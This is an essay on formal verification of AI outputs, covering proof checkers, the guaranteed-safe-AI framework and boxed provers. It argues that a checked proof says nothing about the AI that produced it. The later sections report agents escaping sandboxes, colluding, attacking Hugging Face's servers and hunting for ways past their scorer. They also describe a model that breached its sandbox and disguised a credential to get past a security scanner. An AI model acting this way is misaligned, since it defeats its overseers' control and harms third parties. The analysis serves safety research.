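# Formal verification of AI outputs and the risk from the AI that produces them

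## What a checked proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a circuit or a plan has a stated property. The work has long been slow and specialised, which limited it to small pieces of critical software. AI systems can now write many of the proofs, and several proposals for safe AI rely on this. In these proposals, a powerful, untrusted AI produces plans, programs or theorems, and people accept only those that come with a proof that a simple program can check. Proponents have argued that people then need not trust the AI, while critics reply that somebody still has to keep it under control while it writes the proofs. Both positions depend on what a passed check establishes.

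This arrangement predates modern AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that runs programs from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it, and the operating system checks the proof. The check does not depend on the supplier's identity or motives, and it requires no cryptography or outside party, as Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code*. In the AI proposals, the supplier is an AI system.

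### Proofs and checkers

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precise logical language. Each statement is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed rule. Because the rules are mechanical, a program called the checker can test every statement. The generator, sometimes called the prover, is the AI system that produces an output together with its proof. The certificate is the proof or any other checkable evidence that comes with the output. The specification is the formal statement of what an acceptable output must satisfy.

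A small case from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, shows the division of labour. Take two variables, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions: (1) x or y; (2) x or not y; (3) not x or y; (4) not x or not y. The claim is that no choice of values meets all four. A certificate for it needs two more lines:

- Line 5 states that x is true, with a pointer to conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would fail.
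- Line 6 states a contradiction, with a pointer to lines 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails.

The checker only follows the pointers, which the generator had to search for. With two variables, the generator could have tried all four combinations, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, and every known method for problems of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case. For richer logical languages, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Checking an existing proof takes no ingenuity and always finishes, though the work grows with the proof's length, and machine-written proofs can be very long.

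The checker can be small because checking a proof is easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that it is a needle. It estimates that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker. Checkers in daily use are somewhat larger. In Lean, a system in which people and AI models write proofs as code, the checker is called the kernel and has about 5,000 lines, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026). That is still short enough for people to audit. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second, separate checker for Lean proofs. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can re-check all of mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics.

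Only an acceptance supports a claim, because a checker may reject a good certificate. According to Philipp, such a rejection reduces coverage but never soundness.

A passed check also doesn't show what the proved statement means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats "does the theorem have a valid proof" and "what does the theorem statement mean" as separate questions, and the kernel checks only the first. People have to compare the statement with what they intended. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what people take it to mean, includes the checker and the reviewed statement but not the generator. In the chip-design project described in *AI with Authority,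 from Application to Silicon* (2026), no person reviews any proof, and trust in the mathematics rests on the kernel and the statement, whichever model wrote the proof.

### The three-part framework

For a theorem in pure mathematics the statement is enough. A plan that acts on the physical world needs something more, because whether it is safe depends on how the world responds. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework for such cases under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

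- The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's environment, from which one can work out what would happen as a result of a given output.
- The specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the AI system, or its output, meets the specification relative to the model.

In the formal version of the definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the AI's next observation. An AI policy is a rule for choosing actions based on past observations and actions. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

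"Verifier" is a broader term than "checker". The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing near the bottom. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a formal proof that the probability is zero relative to the model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, and level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs because people then need to understand only the checker.

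The world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one, so that it can leave a quantity open. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50, which can be accurate without being exact. The model needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system can do and perhaps more. A guarantee that covers every possibility in such a model also covers whatever the real system does.

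Many of these proposals then add a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's outputs take effect only if there is a proof that they meet the specification.

### The tank

A tank holds 100 units of water and now contains 60. Water flows in at a rate that can vary between 4 and 12 units an hour. An AI proposes to release 8 units an hour for 8 hours. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 in that time. The world model consists of the starting level, the limits on the inflow, and the rule that the level equals the starting level plus what has flowed in minus what has flowed out. It attaches no probabilities to the inflow. The certificate has four lines:

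1. After t hours, at most 12t units have flowed in.
2. After t hours, exactly 8t units have flowed out.
3. The level after t hours is therefore at most 60 + 12t − 8t = 60 + 4t.
4. For t up to 8, this is at most 92, which is below 100.

The argument covers every pattern of inflow within the limits. A tester who tried only whole-number rates, changing once an hour, would have to run 9^8 patterns, about 43 million, and would still miss every pattern with a fractional rate. In the framework's terms, the specification takes the value 1 for this schedule and this model, and the proof is short enough for level 10.

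The four lines prove a property of a schedule, within a model, over eight hours. The time limit matters because the worst-case level reaches 100 after ten hours, and the certificate would not support a longer run at the same rate. Within these limits, the result is as certain as arithmetic, and it would be equally certain if a student had written the proof.

For the same reason, the proof carries no information about the AI. The theorem has terms for the inflow, the release and the level, but none for the computer on which the generator ran, anything the generator sent over a network during its search, or files it changed along the way. Dalrymple and colleagues write that their approach is agnostic about how the AI system came to be and what containment surrounds it. But their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the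 specification. Read strictly, this requirement would cover more than the schedule. If the generator could access the valve's controller while it was still computing, that would bear directly on whether the tank overflows. A model that left this out, as the tank model and any model of water alone do, would not meet the definition.

### Generator risk and the routes to harm

Generator risk is the harm the generator can cause in any way the check does not cover. False assurance is confidence in the generator's safety beyond what a passed check supports. For example, the proof for the tank schedule is correct, but an operator acts on false assurance if they conclude from it that the AI is reliable and connect the AI to the plant's network.

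Harm from an arrangement of this kind can come by five routes.

- The output violates the specification within the world model. A release of 6 units an hour would do so, because the level could reach 108. A working checker closes this route.
- The generator acts while it trains or runs, before anyone has checked an output.
- An accepted output carries a hidden message. Any constant release of 7 units an hour or more keeps the tank from overflowing for 8 hours, so the generator has a choice of rates, and the choice can encode something for a reader who knows the code. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* takes this up as one of the common objections to the framework.
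- The specification or the world model has a gap. A release of 50 units an hour meets the specification, but it would empty the tank within two hours, and nothing in the specification protects whoever lives downstream. An inflow of 14 units an hour, which the model excludes, would fill the tank under the approved schedule in 6 hours and 40 minutes.
- The checker has a fault and accepts a false proof. Lean's developers repaired two faults of this type within a week in July 2026, according to the release notes *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* and *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*.

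Some of this harm can occur even when the AI behaves well. For example, a storm can bring more inflow than was modelled, no matter who wrote the schedule. Gaps and faults become a risk from the AI when it finds them and chooses outputs that exploit them.

A simple rule of probability, the union bound, connects the routes to the total. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Write p with a label for the probability that harm comes by each route:

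P(harm) ≤ p(violation) + p(running) + p(message) + p(gap) + p(checker)

The rule holds even if the routes are not independent, which matters because a generator that would exploit one route might well exploit another. The rule does require a complete list of routes. The total also cannot be smaller than its largest term.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of harm through a violation within the model is one in a thousand, the chance of harm through something the generator does while it runs is one in a hundred, and the other three terms are zero. The sum is 0.011. If formal verification cuts the first term to one in a million, the sum falls to 0.010001. That term is a thousand times smaller, but the bound is only about 9% lower, and reducing the term further would barely help because the sum cannot fall below 0.01. Halving the chance of harm while the generator runs would have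 lowered the original sum more, to 0.006.

If the chance of harm while the generator runs had instead been one in a million, the same gain in verification would have reduced the sum from 0.001001 to 0.000002, a factor of about 500. How much a proof reduces the overall risk therefore depends on how likely harm is by the routes the proof does not cover.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a closely related point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

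P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. For the tank, the proof makes the chance of an overflow zero if the argument is sound. All the remaining risk is therefore the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of an overflow if it is.

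Ord and colleagues say the soundness of an argument depends on whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. They think it not unreasonable to put the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation at one in a thousand. A mechanical check removes nearly all of that risk but does little to show that the theory or the model is adequate. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this limit and adjust the guarantee for it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an invented ε of one in a thousand per hour, the proven guarantee that the tank will not overflow in eight hours should hold with a probability of at least 99.2%.

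Estimates of this kind usually rest on how often honest people make mistakes, and Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside. An estimate for an untrusted generator can't do that. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious ones. Because such a generator may be looking for a gap in the model or a fault in the checker, the rate of honest error is a poor guide to how often it will find one.

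## The argument that the AI need not be trusted

If a generator may be searching for faults, people need a safeguard that works whatever its intentions. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argue that mathematical proof is such a safeguard. They call it humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

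### Proof against an adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that some AGIs will be hostile or will serve hostile people. They consider most current safety work, which tries to bring a model's behaviour closer to human preferences, valuable but inadequate, because anyone can alter an open-source model and because a determined user can still bring out bad behaviour that training has only made rarer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing can also fail, because a system could recognise the test environment and behave well only there, or someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect.

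Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it becomes. Proofs are also easy to check. The checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, has 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. An AGI can therefore write both the program and the proof, and as long as it does not write the checker, people can validate the proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AGI.

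Searching for a proof takes the most computation, and they would leave that to AI. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but a prover that can split a proof into two parts has far less to search. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, a proof of 40 symbols has about 1.1 trillion, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols have about 2.1 million in total. They were optimistic partly because AI provers had improved from proving 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

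They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find it. This is right for a fully described machine. If the machine is secure, a proof of its security exists, although it may be far too long for anyone to find. But the theorem doesn't show that a proof about one program protects people from the AI that wrote the program.

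### Premises and conclusions

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. No system can construct a valid proof of a false statement.
2. A small program written by people can tell valid proofs from invalid ones.
3. This program's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof, whoever wrote them and for whatever reason.
4. An output takes effect only if the program accepts a proof that the output meets its specification.
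5. The checker is sound as installed, so neither the program nor the machine it runs on lets an invalid proof through.

It follows that every output that takes effect meets its specification, whatever the generator's aims. A stronger conclusion, that the generator is safe to build and run, needs two more premises:

6. The specification captures the harm, so no output that meets it does harm in the real world.
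7. The generator can affect the world only through outputs that have passed the check.

Proponents often assume that the checker is sound, that the specification is adequate and that there are no other channels, but they state these assumptions much less often.

The conclusion about outputs follows if "meets its specification" means meeting it within the world model. The tank's certificate, for example, holds only for the inflows that its model allows.

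Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the assumption about the checker in a list of research problems. They write that the core of the system's security rests on the hardware that checks proofs, which should ideally be provably safe against specified levels of attack. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already hacked formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the underlying hardware.

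Even if every accepted output is correct, it doesn't follow that the generator need not be trusted. Suppose a generator returns the correct certificate for the four conditions on x and y, but copies itself to an outside server while it searches. The checker is right to accept the certificate, and every accepted output meets its specification, but the operators have lost control of the generator.

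Tegmark and Omohundro's point that proofs can be validated regardless of their author's alignment supports only the conclusion about outputs. They also write that no AI, however superintelligent, can do what is provably impossible, but this would restrain the generator only if someone had proved something about the generator itself or the machines around it. The later defence *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* states the claim more narrowly, as verifying that outputs conform to the specification "within certain bounds".

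### Earlier proposals for a boxed prover

The idea of getting useful work from a hostile AI by filtering its answers goes back at least to 2010, and the early versions focused mostly on the channel between the AI and the world. Paul Christiano (2010) posed the problem as a puzzle in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A genie far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined hates its owner and wants to destroy civilisation. The puzzle assumes that the genie is trapped in a bottle and can affect the world only by speaking through a filter, which the owner can program at will.

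A related post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, describes a cryptographic scheme meant to confine the AI. If a problem has a single answer that a program can verify, people see the answer only if it passes the check. If several answers would pass, the AI gains some influence over people by choosing among them. Forum users also discussed a two-stage version. People would first build an AI that takes mathematical statements in a simple formal notation and returns proofs. They would keep it confined, send its output only to a proof checker, and use it to prove that the code of a second AI is correct.

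Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* develops the idea of a boxed prover through a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that its safety depends on how well its designers can give it the goal of doing nothing else. They end up with a system confined to questions of provability in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes how such a system could work. Only the theorem checker reads what the AI writes. The checker releases a single bit, indicating whether it received a correct proof, and discards the proof. The scheme extends to every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check efficiently.

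One bit is enough to tell the tank's operators whether a schedule they wrote is safe, but if they ask whether a safe eight-hour schedule exists, a "yes" doesn't tell them how much water to release. A boxed prover therefore suits people who have a design but lack a proof. *AI boxing*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes the general difficulty of finding a channel that carries information that matters to larger events without letting the AI manipulate its operators. According to the article, people might be able to learn safely from a boxed AI that particular theorems have proofs, but there is no known way to save the world with that knowledge.

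Sarma and Hay made the same connection in an academic paper, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), which surveyed research problems relevant to "oracles". The word covers both modular systems that answer narrow questions and a superintelligence that only answers questions.

Tegmark and Omohundro would let the AI output much more information than the one-bit designs allow. People would keep and run the program that the AI writes, which makes the method far more useful but also gives the AI far more influence on the world. The case for safety then depends much more on the specification.

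### When a computation is dangerous

Tegmark and Omohundro write that AGI computations are "only dangerous for us when they lead to harmful actions". This is hard to dispute, since a computation that affects nothing outside itself could not injure anyone. But it supports the safety of the generator only if checked outputs are the only possible source of harmful actions. A generator runs on a physical computer, often with access to files and network connections, and people may read what it writes. Any of these can lead to an action before there is a proof to check.

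The paper describes one such path in its discussion of who should control nuclear weapons, where it says that AGIs will likely be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. If that is right, an engineer who discusses a draft specification with the generator is a possible path from the generator's computations to harmful actions. The one-bit designs avoid this by letting only a program read the AI's output.

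The sentence about computations has a more defensible purpose in context. It follows a call to build safety into the physical, digital and social infrastructure that AGIs interact with, as well as into the AGIs. Checks would then be made at dangerous devices as well as on the AI's output. In the paper's example, a terrorist group uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Under the proposal, data-centre chips would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drone control systems would operate only with a proof of safety. The group would have to get past each of these checks. The proposal would use such "provably compliant hardware" to make the premise about channels true, at least for the most dangerous actions.

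But the plan would require a powerful generator to run on ordinary machines before the protections exist. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people needed "gargantuan effort" to build and verify a whole operating system, and that AI must therefore build the new infrastructure, rapidly and at scale. They would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run AGIs and the factories that make those chips. This order would reduce the danger somewhat, but the generator could still misuse any device that did not yet have a check.

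### The verified AI and the AI that writes it

Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee applies to the AI that people deploy. They expect that AI to be conventional software with a proof of its good behaviour, and generally not a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify formally. Neural networks would help to discover algorithms, write programs and search for proofs, but they would have no such proof themselves.

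This proposal is hard to reconcile with a rule they state elsewhere. Anyone who wants to be sure that their AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons must "never run versions that don't provably obey" those requirements. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid running an unverified neural network at AGI level, even to write proofs. The proposal is consistent with the rule only if something less capable than AGI can do the work.

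A neural network holds much of its knowledge in a form that nobody can read, and that knowledge must be converted into code before a proof can apply to it. One option is for the AI to write out what it knows, as scientists do when they put their understanding of gravity into symbols. Humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need at least AGI-level intelligence to convert all of its knowledge into code. In that case the method might become available only after someone has built AGI, which some researchers believe would be too late.

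In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people can extract. This is encouraging, but it would mean that extraction works best on the systems that are most dangerous to run unverified.

The other option is to have a second AI study the first, with full access to the trained network. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Another talk titled *Provably Safe AI* includes a small demonstration by Tegmark and Ziming Liu. They trained a recurrent neural network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to extract the learned algorithm as Python code. They used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

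The demonstration shows that extraction can work without AGI when the algorithm is simple and people already know what it should do. Tegmark calls it a toy example, and it is weak evidence about networks that have learned to design chips or run power grids. If extraction from those networks needs a powerful second AI, people have to control that AI too.

Tegmark and Omohundro make another concession about specifications, which they want to keep in human hands, "but assisted by AGI" to ensure that they include every desirable property. A hostile AGI could fail to mention the property it intended to violate, and the later proof would still be valid. People would have to rely on the AGI's honesty or notice the omission themselves. To reduce the difficulty, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as the requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer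 without valid credentials.

### Trust in the 2024 framework

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, pay more attention to the AI that does the proving. They compare their rule that the verifier must approve every output with earlier work on "boxing", including a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Boxing proposals tend to restrict the kinds of channel an AI may use, whereas the verifier checks what comes through the channel.

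The framework's mathematical definition makes a similar assumption about channels, because the AI policy chooses only from a given set of actions. The proof does not cover what the computer does while it works out a choice, unless the people who set up the model included that in the set.

The authors add protections for the proof-writing AI that are separate from the proof check. They would keep it below ASL-4 on the AI Safety Levels, a scale that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2023. They describe ASL-3 as covering systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy, and ASL-4 and above as generally referring to human-level and superhuman intelligence. Their example is an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. It would train on mathematics and computer science, know little about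 the rest of the world, and never learn to communicate with people outside formal reasoning. They believe such AI could automate much of the work at a near-expert level without raising significant safety concerns.

This amounts to a case for trusting the generator because it is weak and isolated. That case is plausible, but it is different from the claim that alignment doesn't matter, and it has gaps. The computer science literature covers operating systems and security, which is what an AI would need to know to escape confinement. The training plan also begins with an ASL-3 system that indexes the existing literature, so the narrow prover would not be the only AI involved.

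An AI that knows only mathematics could not write a world model for a car or a hospital. One proposal for such tasks is to use AI systems with broader knowledge, such as language models that write world models as programs. A proof checker can't verify that a model matches reality, so people have to provide the protection. One of the stronger options for world models is to have human domain experts audit the whole model, and one for specifications is to have AI write the parts and people audit all of them.

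The proposal would also use AI to criticise candidate specifications and to find cases where two of them give different results. People don't need to trust the AI to examine the cases it produces, but they wouldn't see any that it withheld.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection. Operators would monitor the deployed AI for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system would take over if they had to disable the AI. These measures protect people once the AI's outputs are in use, but the generator has already been running by then.

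## What the AI can do before any output is checked

Before a generator can submit a certificate to the proof checker, a company has to train, store and run it, and the generator could do harm at any of these stages. This is the critics' central objection to the claim that nobody needs to trust the AI. They accept that false statements have no valid proofs, but dispute the premise that the generator can affect the world only through outputs that have passed the check.

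### From training to the first certificate

During training, a developer gives a model a very large number of practice tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Many of these tasks now run on real computers, with a command line, files and sometimes web access, so the model is already acting on its surroundings before anyone asks it for a proof.

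The developer then stores the trained network as a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the check, and a model with enough access could send out a copy itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists this "self-exfiltration" among the risks at the level of ability the framework is intended for, along with systems that replicate on their own or exploit human psychology.

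The model also has opportunities to act while it runs. The search for a hard proof can take hours or days, and operators may give the model tools, let it keep notes, and run many copies of it in parallel.

A check at the end reveals nothing about these stages, because its verdict depends only on the statement and the proof. Let H be the event that the generator does something harmful during a run, and C the event that the checker accepts its certificate. By Bayes' theorem,

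P(H | C) = P(C | H) P(H) / P(C)

If harmful and harmless runs produce good certificates equally often, acceptance leaves the probability that a run was harmful unchanged. Acceptance could even raise that probability slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the generator seizes extra computers for its search in 1% of runs, and that these harmful runs succeed 90% of the time, while runs that stay within its limits succeed 60% of the time. An accepted certificate then raises the probability that the run was harmful from 1% to about 1.5%.

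The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, again an invented figure, then the chance that at least one of 4,000 independent runs does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4000, or about 3.9%. Runs are not independent if the copies of the AI can communicate, and a weakness that one copy finds can raise the chance of harm from all the others.

Proponents have partly accepted this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the aim as building "a high security containment solution" for an advanced AI while still letting people get useful information from it. Unless the world model includes the computer running the AI, ordinary computer security has to provide that containment.

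### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on an inquiry it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's report is the main source for the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

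The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a secret string, the "flag", from the target. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

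The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used this service to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the message board that grew from it. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

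From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. METR found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group and had a general tendency to help their "peers".

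OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. A monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package service. It took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found a new way out the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

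The attack began as an attempt to pass a check on outputs. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. They spent days looking for ways to get past that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented it, so the correct flags alone would have passed.

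METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would show. OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding solutions to their tasks. METR's explanation seems more plausible, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. However, METR's evidence has a weakness, because the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They did this because they had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long. METR did not notice the model lying, but could not rule it out.

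Under either explanation, the damage was a by-product of the agents' efforts to pass. A better check on their final answers would not have prevented it, and might have given them more reason to look for a way around that check.

### From a cyber test to a proof task

The incident is limited evidence about theorem provers. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, so breaking into systems was much closer to their assigned work than it would be for a system that proves theorems. The incident also involved no formal proofs, so it has no bearing on whether an AI can get a false proof past a sound checker. It does test the premise that an AI can affect the world only through its checked outputs. OpenAI intended each agent to affect nothing outside its test, and this failed on a large scale. Developers therefore cannot take the premise for granted, though one failure does not show how often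 it fails.

Some of the causes could also arise in proof work. In OpenAI's internal trials, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some verification tasks are also impossible, because a buggy program has no proof of correctness. A sound checker would reject anything the generator submitted for such a program, but a persistent generator might then look for another way to pass, such as attacking the computer that runs the checker.

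OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to be highly persistent. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. A developer who wants proofs of hard theorems has good reason to train for the same persistence.

Agents also behaved this way before the cyber test. During training in May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach some files it needed, so it tried to break into the package service to get them. A few days later, another agent lacked a data file about proteins and left a note asking other agents to supply it. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as the run went on. The training process had sometimes rewarded them for it. These were ordinary office and research tasks, which weakens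 the objection that the agents broke rules only because their job was hacking. The incidents also show that a generator can act outside its limits during training, long before anyone would have asked it for an output to verify.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold up, developers can greatly reduce the risk while the generator runs, but by controlling what it does rather than by verifying its output.

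An attack on this scale may have been rare, but unwanted behaviour by agents is more common. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The paused long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI also described an earlier case involving a model that produced important mathematics. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, a geometry problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given n points in a plane. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model and reports OpenAI's statement that outside mathematicians had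 reviewed the result.

OpenAI designed this model to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when a limited number of staff began to use it, the model often kept trying after it met a restriction, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user.

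In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its training method on GitHub.

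OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by an AI model from a different company. The method was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread the same way, and closing the submission would not have undone that.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that every step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

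After incidents like these, OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

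None of this affected the disproof of the conjecture. The case shows that one model can both prove theorems and break its limits, and that people who look only at its theorems would not find out that it had broken them. It doesn't show that proving theorems causes a model to break its limits, because OpenAI does not describe any misconduct during the mathematical work.

### Machine-checked results from unreleased models

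The unit distance result relied on human reviewers, but more recent results come with proofs that a machine can check. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then its next major model, had solved ten longstanding problems in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published formal proofs in Lean for all ten, with no steps left unproved. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charges for an existing model, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

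OpenAI published these proofs before it released the model that produced them. In its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI explains that it tests its models on open research problems during development. The model must therefore be running at close to full strength while OpenAI is still finding out what it can do.

The same month, the company warned that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its risk framework. The model that wrote the ten Lean proofs might therefore also be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

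A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another internal model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results and that many have Lean versions. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

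International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately in a reasonable time. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

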